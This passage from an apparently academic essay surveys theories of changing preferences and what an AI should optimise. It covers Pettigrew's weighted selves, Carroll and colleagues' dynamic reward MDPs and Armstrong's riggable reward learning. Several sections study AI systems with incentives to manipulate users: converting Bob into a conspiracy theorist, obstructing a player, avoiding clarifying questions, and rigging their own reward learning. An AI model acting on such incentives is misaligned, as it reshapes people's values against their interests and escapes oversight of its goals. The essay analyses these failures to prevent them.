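| Weight of January Alice | Weight of June Alice | Option A | Option B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 | B |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 4.8 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | A |
| 0 | 1 | 8 | 3 | A |
| 0.6 | 0.4, with June scores doubled | 7.6 | 6 | A |

The top row gives the present-aim theory's recommendation, and the fourth row gives Bykvist's. For weightings between these two, option B wins whenever January Alice has more than five ninths of the weight. Pettigrew's own example is Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She scores conservation at 5 and would still do so if she took that job. She scores police work at 3, but it would change her, and she would then score it at 10. If her past selves have no weight, she should join the police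 as long as her present self has less than five sevenths of the weight.

### What sets the weights?

Pettigrew holds that rationality places few limits on the weights we give our different selves, and that the limits that do exist have more to do with morality. He offers considerations that people might find helpful rather than a rule. All of them draw on Parfit's idea that we should care more about the selves we are more closely connected to. Two selves may be connected because they share memories and beliefs, because they share values, or because one benefits from the other's sacrifices.

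Alice could weight her future selves by connectedness. Option A changes her outlook more than option B does, so she might give a weight of 0.2 to the June Alice that option A produces and 0.4 to the one that option B produces. Option A would then score 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2, against 4.8 for option B. The more an influence changes her, the less her later approval of it counts. This partly protects her from manufactured contentment, but it would equally discount the approval of an Alice who had grown wiser. Connectedness also gives different answers at different ages. The young nobleman can give little weight to the landowner he will become, because they share so few ideals, and the landowner can dismiss the young socialist he once was for the same reason.

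A further question is whether past selves should have any weight. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew replies with the case of Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and had hoped she would go to university. If Roshni is almost undecided and lets her grandmother's hope tip the balance, few people would say that she had reasoned badly. Pettigrew thinks we may treat our own past selves in the same way. Suppose that last autumn Alice gave up her evenings to a cooking course so that she could eat well this year, and that at that time she would have scored option A at 0 and option B at 9. If that past self has a weight of 0.1 and the January and June selves have 0.45 each, option B wins by 4.95 to 4.5. If only the January and June selves counted, with equal weights, option A would win.

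Not every apparent conflict with the past needs this treatment. Pettigrew describes Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always valued facing death without religion, but whose terror on his deathbed tempts him to call a priest. On Pettigrew's account, Bill's values haven't changed, and calling a priest out of fear would go against them. Brenda, by contrast, is converted by spending days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, and asks for a priest when a car accident on the way home leaves her dying. It seems fine for her to do so. If Alice's order for fast food is like Bill's wish for a priest, the assistant can refuse it based on her present values alone. It needs to assign weights to her past and present values only if her values have changed, as Brenda's did.

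The theory's greatest weakness as a guide to action is that it leaves people free to choose the weights. Two people could agree on every number in Alice's original table, follow Pettigrew's method correctly, and still recommend opposite options because one gives January Alice a weight of 0.6 and the other gives her 0.5. They could see from the method exactly what they disagree about, but they would need some further reason to prefer one weight, and the considerations about connectedness are too imprecise to justify a choice between numbers that close.

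### What fixes the scale?

As the last row of the table shows, the weighted sum needs a common scale, just as adding two reward functions did. Pettigrew accepts this. His theory needs a common zero point as well as a common unit, because each option produces a different June Alice. Adding just over one point to the scores of the June Alice who results from option A would reverse the decision.

His solution, called matching intervals, relies on a person's ability to compare differences. Suppose that January Alice scores a year with her friends at 10 and a year without them at 4. June Alice may not be able to say how strongly she now likes option A in absolute terms. But if she judges that her liking for it has grown by as much as her friends' company was worth to her in January, it has grown by 6, from 2 to 8. A second such judgement, about a different outcome, fixes the rest of her scale.

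People do make such comparisons, so the proposal isn't hopeless. But it depends heavily on June Alice's memory, and January Alice has to guess what June Alice would say. In a close choice like this one, an error of slightly more than one point can change which option wins, so the method looks more useful for lopsided choices.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that we can cleanly separate the weights from the scores. Alice's January score for option A might consist of 1 point for its effect on her health and 1 point because she would at least be happy. Giving June Alice a weight of 0.4 would then count that happiness twice. Pettigrew's distinction between local and averaged utilities is supposed to prevent this, since a local score should leave out concern for what other selves want. But people's current values include concern for their own future, and it is hard to see how Alice could reliably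 subtract it.

### When the weights move

Carroll and colleagues also object that if people reassess the weights at every decision, even reasonable choices of weights could lead to inconsistent plans. Suppose that Alice's tastes will change by June whatever she does, so that she will then score A at 8 and B at 3. She always gives her present self a weight of 0.6 and the other self 0.4. In January she prefers B, by 4.8 to 4.4. In June she prefers A, by 5.6 to 4.2. If the assistant starts on setting A and charges a small fee for each change, she will pay to leave A in January and pay again to return to it in June, although she could have kept A all along without paying.

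Pettigrew concedes that his theory makes people exploitable in this way but denies that this makes them irrational. The trap requires a particular pair of offers, which Alice may never receive. More importantly, no fixed set of preferences would have served her better in every situation. Preferring A from the start would have saved her the two fees, but if the January choice had been final, it would have left her with an option that January Alice likes less. He contrasts this with someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability. That person could switch to beliefs that would do better on average across all the bets they might face, whatever the world is like. We can make that comparison because the value of winning a bet stays the same, whereas Alice has no constant standard for judging her changing preferences.

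Alice could avoid the problem by giving every self the same weight at every time, since she would then prefer A by 5 to 4.5 in both months. Pettigrew thinks rationality can't require this, because it would alienate people from their decisions. Alice would have to give her eighty-year-old self, with whom she may share few memories or values, as much say as her present self.

The defence rebuts the charge of irrationality, but it leaves Alice in the nobleman's position. If she foresees in January that she will change the setting in June, her January weights give her a reason to lock it, and her new weights in June will give her a reason to break the lock. Pettigrew discusses a similar case, in which Fernando can sign an irrevocable agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, knowing that when he retires he will want his children to have it. A theory that calculates the best choice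 at each moment doesn't by itself determine whether the earlier choice should bind the later self. Carroll and colleagues regard Pettigrew's book as a significant step forward, though they report that Paul, who reviewed it in 2022, was not convinced.

### Do earlier decisions bind?

Brian Hedden's *Reasons without Persons* (2015) defends time-slice rationality, a view that gives an earlier decision no special authority over a later self. On this view, what it is rational for someone to do or believe at a time depends only on their state of mind at that time, and their beliefs about their own attitudes at other times play the same role as their beliefs about other people's attitudes. One of Hedden's reasons is that questions of identity can be hard to answer, as when someone divides into two, and it would be odd if we had to settle them before we could say what a person should believe.

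On this view, June Alice should treat her January instruction as she would a note from a well-informed friend. It is good evidence about her health if it reminds her of a blood test she had forgotten, but she has no rational duty to comply if it only records what she used to want. January Alice may care a great deal about June Alice, but it wouldn't be irrational for her to give June Alice no weight. Hedden also doesn't see a problem for his view in cases where someone's choices at different times add up to a loss. Several people can each choose sensibly and together produce a result none of them wanted, and he thinks one person's successive selves can do the same.

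Hedden's view explains why June Alice need not feel guilty about having changed. It is less convincing when applied to someone who starts a new diet every Monday and drops it every Tuesday, acting on that day's preferences. We would normally criticise such a person, not just call them unlucky. Hedden could reply that they are ineffective but not irrational, but then his notion of rationality leaves out much of what people want from a theory of how to choose over time.

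In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argued that an intention is more than a strong desire, because it settles what the person will do. Once Alice has decided to eat salad this week, she can do her shopping, arrange lunch with a friend who likes the same café, and stop thinking about it. People have limited time to deliberate and need to coordinate with others and with themselves, so it is reasonable for them not to reconsider a decision without a good reason. A foolish plan doesn't become sensible because Alice made it, but she should normally keep to a plan she has made until something relevant changes.

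Temptation is harder, because at noon the burger does seem better to Alice. In a 1998 paper on the stability of intention, Bratman proposed that it can be rational to stick to a plan against a present preference if one would later be glad to have stuck to it and would regret having given in. Alice passes this test at noon because she knows she will regret the burger by two o'clock. She therefore has a reason, independent of her noon preference, to eat the salad, and an assistant that reminds her of her plan helps her act on that reason.

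The test gives a different result for a lasting change. If Alice's tastes have shifted by June and stay that way, she won't regret in December that she dropped her January plan, so the plan no longer has this claim on her. The same is true of the nobleman if he grows old as a contented landowner. Bratman's account supports holding Alice to her decision through a bad afternoon, but not through a genuine change of mind. However, an assistant can influence what she later regrets. Under option A, Alice has no regrets in December because the assistant spent the year soothing them away.

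## What should a machine optimise when a person's reward function can change?

An assistant that maximises reward has to score its actions with some reward function, so if Alice's function changes during the year, the designer has to specify which version scores which lunch. Under January Alice's function, encouraging good habits scores 6 and soothing her worries scores 2. Under June Alice's, encouraging good habits scores 3 and soothing her worries scores 8. The choice also affects how the assistant tries to influence Alice, because an assistant scored by June Alice's function earns more reward if it makes her easy to please. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose and find that each one either rewards influence that people may not want or is so cautious that the assistant often does nothing.

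### A decision problem in which the person changes

Their dynamic reward MDP adds a changing person to the ordinary Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- a set $S$ of external states
- a set $\Theta$ of the person's possible cognitive states θ
- a set $A$ of actions that the machine can take
- a transition function $T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$, which gives the probabilities of the next external state and the next cognitive state
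- a reward function $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ for each θ

Each $R_\theta$ can score steps that happen while the person is in some other cognitive state, so the model can represent January Alice's dismay at a burger that June Alice enjoys. Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best available reward-learning method would output if applied to that person now. They don't have to decide whether Alice's deepest values have changed or the method has only picked up a mood, because a designer has to deal with the apparent change either way.

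A policy π is optimal with respect to θ if no other policy has a higher expected total when $R_\theta$ scores every step. That total is

$$V_\theta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(s_0,a_0,s_1)+\dots+R_\theta(s_{H-1},a_{H-1},s_H)\mid\pi\big].$$

Here $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps the machine plans for. The problem is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal for every θ the person could reach. A change in someone's reward function doesn't always create ambiguity. In the usual canteen, a patient Alice eats salad every day whether she has $R_1$ or $R_2$, so both versions of her would give the assistant the same orders.

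### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them puts him in an "influenced" state for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his "natural" state. The two reward functions are:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob doesn't want to see this material even if he becomes a believer, and influenced Bob wants to see it even if he stops believing. Suppose Bob starts in his natural state. Over three steps, the totals are:

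| Who scores the steps | Always do nothing | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob scores all three | 30 | −300 |
| Influenced Bob scores all three | −300 | 300 |
| Bob scores each step as he is at the time | 30 | 100 |

The best policies in the first two rows are opposites, so the problem is normatively ambiguous. In the third row, natural Bob scores the first exposure at −100, and influenced Bob scores the next two at 100 each. Over two steps, constant exposure totals 0 and inaction totals 20. A machine that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will leave him alone if it plans two steps ahead, but will turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans three or more.

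A defender of adding up the scores could say that if becoming a conspiracy theorist were so bad for Bob, natural Bob would have given it a lower score. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting. Over 100 steps, natural Bob would have to score the first exposure below −8,900 to prevent his own conversion. But influenced Bob could respond by raising his scores, natural Bob could lower his again, and so on indefinitely. The defender could answer that the scores should measure how well Bob's life is going at each moment, which neither Bob can adjust at will. This is a better reply, but it requires a common scale for the two Bobs, which neither Bob's preferences provide.

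### Eight objectives

To choose a policy in an ambiguous problem, the designer needs a function $U(\xi)$ that scores each course of events ξ, including the sequence of cognitive states in it. Several candidates for $U$ refer to $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, the policy of always doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences someone if it makes any sequence of cognitive states more or less likely than $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ would. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it influences the person, even if only as a side effect of pursuing something else.

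The second test case, adapted from Parfit, is Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him to start. Once he lives as a poet, though, he dislikes it and scores each further step at −10.

The table gives each objective and the policy it recommends for Bob, who starts in his natural state with three steps to go, and for Derek. The machine maximises the expected value of each formula, where $R_\theta$ is short for $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$.

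| Objective | Formula | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$ | Influence | Do nothing |
| Final reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}$ | Influence | Influence until the last step |
| Initial reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}$ | Do nothing | Influence |
| Natural-shifts reward | $\sum_t\sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta$ | Do nothing | Influence |
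| Constrained real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$, using only policies that don't influence the person | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Myopic reward | $R_{\theta_t}$ for the present step alone | Do nothing | Influence |
| Privileged reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}$ for a chosen $\theta^*$ | Depends on $\theta^*$ | Depends on $\theta^*$ |
| ParetoUD | No sum; see below | Do nothing | Do nothing |

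**Real-time reward** scores each step by the reward function the person has at that step, on the idea that whoever is living through a moment should judge it. Bob's conversion shows one problem with this, and Carroll and colleagues construct a more striking one. A person's natural function gives 5 for inaction and 0 for influence, and their influenced function gives 25 for inaction and 20 for influence, so both selves prefer inaction. But over three steps, a machine that maximises real-time reward influences the person twice and then stops, for a total of 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, while doing nothing would earn 15.

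The two functions in this example differ only by a constant of 20. If we subtracted 20 from all the influenced self's scores, its preferences would stay the same, but the machine would do nothing. Someone who thinks rewards measure happiness could say the 20 points are real and the machine is right to make the person happier. But when a designer learned the rewards from people's preferences, the constant may mean nothing, and the machine would be overruling both selves because of it.

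**Final reward** scores every step by the reward function the person has at the end. This is reasonable in that people often judge events better in retrospect, as when a patient is glad to have had a painful operation. But it also lets the machine raise the score by changing the person's reward function. A single exposure to conspiracy theories makes Bob score that exposure at 100, whereas doing nothing would earn 10. In Derek's case, the best policy under this objective keeps him working as a poet until the last step and then lets him stop. His old ambition returns, and he approves in retrospect of a life he hated while living it.

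**Initial reward** scores every step by the function the person starts with, which the machine cannot change. This protects natural Bob, but the machine can still have a reason to influence people. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designer learns his reward function, the machine will keep him one, and will convert him back if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his function periodically may not help, because he will still want the same things.

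They also describe lock-in in a version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which a person comes to enjoy whichever task they do. Suppose the player initially cares only about delivering finished soups. On the way back from a corner of the kitchen, they could carry an onion to the pot with almost no extra effort and improve the team's score. A robot that maximises their initial reward would stop them, because carrying even one onion would make them like delivering soups less and carrying onions more. A robot that maximises real-time reward would instead block access to the plates until the player gave in and started carrying onions, because each soup needs three onions but only one plate, which gives someone who enjoys carrying onions more chances to earn reward.

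Derek's case shows that optimising a person's initial reward function can also give the machine an incentive to change the person. Derek's initial function rewards being a poet, but the machine can make him one only by turning him into someone who hates it. The recommendation would stay the same however miserable he became, because the machine scores his life as a poet using the function he had before he tried it.

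**Natural-shifts reward** scores each step by the reward function the person would probably have had at that time if the machine had done nothing. It avoids some lock-in because people change even when machines leave them alone. But it only helps Alice develop as she would have anyway, so it doesn't help her become wiser than that. It also fails Derek because it scores every step by the reward function of the unfulfilled would-be poet he would remain without the assistant.

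**Constrained real-time reward** rules out any policy that influences the person's reward function, then maximises real-time reward among the rest. This is probably too strict for most useful assistants. A therapy chatbot could not treat its users if it had to leave their cognitive states exactly as they would have been without it. In most of the paper's examples, the only optimal policy under this objective is to do nothing.

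**Myopic reward** counts only the reward from the present step. The hope is that a machine that ignores the future will have no reason to shape it. This objective leaves natural Bob alone, but influencing someone can also bring immediate reward. Suppose a trusting reader scores a clickbait headline at 3 and an ordinary one at 2, but clicking on the clickbait leaves them disillusioned with everything they see later. A myopic recommender shows the clickbait every time.

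It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Carroll and colleagues describe recommenders that pick one video at a time according to how long each is likely to keep the user watching over the whole session. Repeatedly retraining such a system on the data it generates improves its predictions of how a session will go under its own later recommendations. If those predictions become accurate enough, the system ends up with the same policy as one that plans the whole session.

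**Privileged reward** scores everything by one function that the designer considers correct. This function might be an estimate of the person's preferences with their biases removed, or the preferences they would have under ideal conditions. This works if the designer chooses well, but the formula doesn't help them choose. Privileging Derek's ambition, for example, would also make him miserable.

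**ParetoUD** combines two conditions. First, the policy must be unambiguously desirable, meaning that every reachable reward function scores it at least as high as doing nothing. Second, it must be Pareto efficient among the policies that pass this test, so that no other such policy is better by one function and at least as good by all the rest. Carroll and colleagues illustrate it with Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. To put numbers on the example, suppose that Taylor's possible selves score the outcomes as follows:

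| | Stays stuck | Becomes a cook | Becomes a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck Taylor | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Taylor the cook | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Taylor the teacher | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The problem is ambiguous because the cook and the teacher disagree about what is best. But all three agree that staying stuck is worst, so under ParetoUD the machine should encourage one of the two careers, and either is acceptable. ParetoUD compares each function's scores only with other scores from the same function, so it needs no common scale, and multiplying the cook's row by ten would not change the result.

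Similar conditions appear in the debate about nudges, which steer people's decisions without forcing them. Paul and Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it made them better off. Pettigrew objected in 2022 that a manipulative nudge can pass this test, and suggested that the person should approve of the nudge both before and after it. Influenced Bob would approve of his conversion, but natural Bob would not. Unambiguous desirability extends Pettigrew's test from a single nudge to a whole policy.

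ParetoUD also gives a veto to every self the machine could produce, including ones it should never produce. Suppose the system could also warn Bob about a conspiracy website. Natural Bob would be glad of the warning, but influenced Bob would resent it. His objection is enough to rule out the warning, even if influenced Bob never comes to exist. This seems to me the main reason ParetoUD so often recommends doing nothing.

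A change can also have unanimous approval and still do harm. Charlie, another of the paper's characters, wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for, so he drinks one. The assistant can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD permits this because each possible Charlie would rather drink two units than one. But anxious Charlie scores his new life at −5 a day, while the original Charlie scored his old one at −1. The anxiety lowers all of anxious Charlie's scores by the same amount, so it doesn't affect his preference for two units over one.

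### Which of these do designers already use?

Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods resemble some of these objectives, although few designers chose them with changing preferences in mind. A recommender system that uses reinforcement learning to maximise clicks resembles real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Inverse reinforcement learning resembles initial reward if the person gives demonstrations before the machine acts.

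RLHF for language models can resemble either of two objectives, depending on what we count as a step. If each word or part of a word is a step, it resembles final reward, because raters judge a reply after reading all of it. If each reply is a step, it resembles myopic reward, because the training considers one reply at a time.

These comparisons depend on the strong assumptions that the state reveals the person's θ, that different people's cognitive states change by the same rules, and that training covers the situations the machine will meet. In practice, a reward model usually mixes answers from many people in many moods. Its objective is closest to a privileged reward, except that nobody chose the reward function and perhaps nobody has ever had it.

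### Does changing the horizon help?

Shortening a machine's planning horizon can prevent some unwanted influence, and Bob was safe from a machine that planned two steps ahead. A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, and it leaves less time for influence to make up for an initial loss of reward. But it can also keep the machine from accounting for the later harm from influence such as clickbait.

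For real-time reward, Carroll and colleagues prove that long horizons lead to influence under certain conditions. Their theorem applies to problems with finitely many states and actions, in which chance plays no part and the person has only two possible reward functions. The person starts with $\theta_0$ and changes to $\theta_1$ only if the machine takes a particular action in a particular state. The change is permanent. Let $\bar r$ be the long-run average real-time reward per step, let $s'$ be the state just after the change, and let $\Pi_0$ be the set of policies that never cause the change. If some policy π satisfies

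$$\bar r(\pi,s',\theta_1)-\max_{\pi_0\in\Pi_0}\bar r(\pi_0,s_0,\theta_0)>\epsilon$$

for some positive ε, then every optimal policy influences the person once the horizon is long enough.

The proof works because reaching $\theta_1$ incurs a fixed loss, while the benefit grows with every later step. The theorem does not cover Bob because he reverts to his natural state when the machine stops. If his conversion were permanent, he would lose 110 points on the first step compared with inaction (−100 instead of 10) and gain 90 on each later step. Over 100 steps, constant exposure would total 9,800 points and inaction 1,000.

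The theorem compares averages from two different reward functions, so it also depends on their relative scale. If we divided influenced Bob's scores by 20, his preferences would stay the same, but each exposure would be worth only 5 to him, less than the 10 that natural Bob assigns to being left alone. The machine would then have no incentive to convert him, however long the horizon. Whether a real system has this incentive may depend on a scale that its designers didn't deliberately choose.

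Outside the theorem's conditions, lengthening and shortening the horizon may both be unsafe. In one of the paper's examples, inaction earns 1 a step. Influence earns −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence is the better policy for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but not for shorter or longer ones. A designer who lengthens the horizon to discourage clickbait might also let the system find a slower strategy, such as addicting users.

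### Turning the problem back into an ordinary one

Even when θ is part of the state, the designer still has a choice to make, as Alice's worry about her health showed. In Bob's case, a single reward function that depends on θ must assign one number to showing conspiracy theories to influenced Bob. Influenced Bob would choose 100, and natural Bob would choose −100. If the designer enters 100, the machine maximises real-time reward. If the designer enters −100, it judges Bob's later life by his earlier values. Entering 0 would give both Bobs equal weight, much like a weighted average of selves. Each of these choices turns Bob's problem into an ordinary Markov decision process.

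Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result, which is that any $U(\xi)$ can be rewritten as the reward in an ordinary Markov decision process. The proof takes three steps:

1. Let each state contain the full history so far, including every earlier cognitive state and action.
2. Let each action add the next event to that history.
3. Give a reward of 0 until the last step, and then a reward of $U(\xi)$ for the whole course of events.

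A policy is optimal in the new problem exactly when it is optimal for $U$ in the original one. For real-time reward, the state needs to contain only the current θ, not the whole history. With three steps, showing Bob conspiracy theories every time earns 100 if $U$ is real-time reward, −300 if it is initial reward and 300 if it is final reward. All three are valid Markov decision processes, so the theorem doesn't determine which one to solve. It does show that standard algorithms can in principle handle a changing person once someone has chosen $U$, though including the full history in the state could make the calculation very slow.

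### Bob and Diana

Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which makes her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she applies these scores even to times when she is tired and won't want the nudge.

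Diana's numbers and transitions are the same as Bob's. Yet many people would say the machine should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if each case has a correct answer, we may be unable to find it from the mathematical structure alone. Any rule that uses only this structure must treat Bob and Diana alike, so if both verdicts are right, the rule gets one case wrong.

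We could question the verdicts, since Diana might have good reasons for wanting an evening on the couch, and a trainer that overrides her wishes could be paternalistic. Carroll and colleagues say the policy of nudging her is hard to assess. We could also doubt the numbers, since a nudge to exercise hardly seems as unwelcome as becoming a conspiracy theorist, though a reward-learning method could easily produce the same numbers for both, especially if it has no common scale for different people.

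If we accept both verdicts, the argument shows that the model leaves something out, not that there is no answer. We know several things about Bob and Diana that the model doesn't include. Bob changes because he comes to believe false things, and Diana changes because exercise gives her more energy. If we told influenced Bob the truth and he accepted it, he might wish he had never seen the material. Diana could know everything about how the nudge works and still be glad of it.

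A fuller model could include such facts. For example, we could add a variable for whether the person's beliefs are true, and choose an objective that scores events as the person would if their beliefs were correct. Bob's and Diana's problems would then differ in structure, and the objective could protect Bob while allowing the trainer to nudge Diana. A designer could even write an objective with a separate rule for each case. The argument therefore rules out only general rules based solely on the original model's transitions and rewards, not every possible $U(\xi)$.

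Information about how people change would help with other cases too. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks which moral preferences an AI should follow when a person's preferences are unstable. It suggests following a later preference if it is better formed than the earlier one, and ignoring a change if the person is no longer weighing all the information in front of them. Designers could give later answers more weight when a change is legitimate, and use methods that tolerate noise when the variation is random.

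These additions still require a value judgement. Someone had to decide that false beliefs disqualify influenced Bob and that tiredness doesn't disqualify Diana in the same way. One could argue that tired people see exercise less clearly, or that energetic people forget what tiredness is like. More facts would help but might not settle this dispute, and for some changes neither self may have the better claim. The comparison between Bob and Diana is consistent with that possibility but isn't evidence for it.

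### What the model leaves out

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are simple. The examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with real users. People's reachable selves may agree about most of what an assistant does, with occasional conflicts like Derek's, or conflicts may be widespread.

The model also assumes that the machine knows all of the person's reward functions and how they change. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the ambiguity remains even with full knowledge. That seems right when asking which objective is correct, but ignorance matters more when choosing an objective to use in practice. A designer who can't predict how Alice will change can't reliably calculate natural-shifts reward or check a policy for ParetoUD.

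Doing nothing is also hard to define. For a social media feed, it could mean showing posts in the order people wrote them, showing random posts, or having no platform at all. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. The choice of default can change whether a system counts as influencing someone. Suppose that without her assistant, Alice would order lunch from an app full of burger advertisements and stop worrying about her health by June. An assistant that soothed her worries at the same pace would then count as having no influence on her.

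Carroll and colleagues' reward functions also can't directly score changes in the person. $R_\theta$ depends on the external state and the action, so natural Bob can object to conspiracy videos, but he can't say that he would enjoy them and objects only to becoming a believer. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score transitions from one reward function to another. This would represent Bob's meta-preference, but influenced Bob would have one too, and he might be glad he was converted.

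They remain cautiously optimistic despite these problems. People help friends whose preferences are changing, usually in ways the friends find acceptable, without a theory of what would be optimal. An AI assistant might do the same. The comparison is encouraging, but a helpful friend doesn't usually search through thousands of ways of changing your mind to find the one that scores best.

### Proposals since 2024

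Some later work assumes that a user's current preferences are the ones that count. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether language models can track a user's preferences as they change over many months. In one item, a simulated user who used to like supportive messages in the form of stories now prefers step-by-step plans. The model must choose among five replies, and the one in the user's original style is a deliberate distractor. This is a sensible test for preferences about style that life events have changed. But training an assistant to do well on this kind of test might also teach it to drop Alice's January instruction as soon as she asks for fast food.

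Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, and treat the task as governing that influence. They criticise ParetoUD for often recommending inaction, which they say always satisfies it. This overstates the problem, because inaction always meets the first condition but fails the second whenever every self agrees that something else is better, as with Taylor. Still, Bob, once influenced, can veto helpful warnings, which suggests that they are right about many realistic cases.

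Kanwal and Tran's own model separates the person's beliefs from their preferences, which makes it easier to distinguish Bob from Diana. It also divides preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. The machine tries to maximise an estimate of the person's true well-being over the whole course of events, subject to constraints that they call meta-preferences. They offer this as a sketch and leave open how to measure well-being or compare it across a changing life.

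One of the constraints, reflective endorsement, limits how dissatisfied the person may be with what happened, judged by their final preferences. On its own, it has the same weakness as final reward, because influenced Bob fully endorses his own conversion. Kanwal and Tran also want to bound manipulation and keep people's beliefs well grounded, and protecting Bob would depend on those requirements.

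Another constraint, inner coherence, limits the conflict between layers. If $D(\theta_t,s_t)$ measures how far the layers disagree at time *t*, the discounted total over the whole course of events must stay below a chosen tolerance:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t D(\theta_t,s_t)\le\varepsilon.$$

One measure Kanwal and Tran suggest is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the probabilities that two layers assign to each action. Suppose Alice would choose a burger 90 percent of the time if she acted on her momentary wants, and 10 percent of the time if she acted on her values. The divergence is about 0.53 bits, on a scale where 0 means complete agreement and 1 means complete disagreement. An assistant could reduce it to 0 by helping her to want what she values. Kanwal and Tran clearly have this kind of change in mind, since their example is someone revising a practical goal to fit a deeper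 commitment. But the assistant could also reduce it to 0 by soothing her worries until she values what she wants, and the measure doesn't distinguish between the two changes.

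## Can a machine learn a person's preferences without shaping them?

Designers must choose an objective, but the machine must also learn how Alice scores outcomes, usually while it is already ordering her lunch. If the designers evaluate the machine by whatever reward function it ends up learning, it can do well by satisfying that function or by steering its learning toward one that is easier to satisfy. Designers can remove much of the incentive to steer. But the remedies work only if there is already a fact about what Alice wants, or if the designers decide what will stand in for one.

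### A machine that avoids asking

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates the problem with an example based on an Eddie Izzard sketch. A machine assigns equal probability to two possible goals, baking cakes and killing people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth 1 if that is the right goal and 0 if it isn't. It can also ask first which goal is right, and the answer will settle its values.

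Suppose the machine scores its future actions by its present, undecided values. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will produce one cake or three deaths, depending on the answer. By its present values these are worth 0.5 and 1.5, so asking is worth 1 on average, and the machine doesn't ask.

If the machine scores each outcome by the values it will have by then, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it now asks. But if it can predict that the answer will be "cake", it avoids the question, because asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while staying undecided still allows three deaths, worth 1.5. Alice's assistant would have the same reason to avoid a question about her health if it could predict that asking would commit it to a goal that is hard to achieve.

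### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turned this into a general theory. They describe a learning process ρ by the probability $P(R\mid h,\rho)$ that it gives to each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$ of actions and observations. The value of a policy π is then

$$V(\pi)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R(h).$$

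The history affects both the score $R(h)$ and the choice of $R$. An action can therefore raise the total by causing better events or by making it more likely that the chosen reward function gives higher scores.

A learning process is **unriggable** if the machine's policy can't change the expected reward function, which is the average of the possible functions weighted by how likely the machine is to learn each one. Otherwise it is riggable. A process is **uninfluenceable** if some rule η links each possible environment μ to probabilities for the reward functions, and the history matters only as evidence about which environment the machine is in:

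$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends and can ask only one parent. Success comes more easily to bankers, so the child will score 10 with the banker's reward function and 1 with the doctor's. The same learning process can have different properties, depending on what the child knows about the parents beforehand:

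| What the child knows | Chance of "banker" if it asks the mother | Chance if it asks the father | The learning is |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answer is an independent coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

In the middle row, the child can't make banking more likely by choosing which parent to ask. But if the mother would in fact say banker and the father doctor, that choice still determines the career. The learning is influenceable because no fact about the parents settles which career is right.

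In the bottom row, the child will even give up reward to get the answer it wants. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal policy never accepts such a guaranteed loss if the process is unriggable. If the process is riggable, there is always some relabelling of the reward functions under which an optimal policy does accept one.

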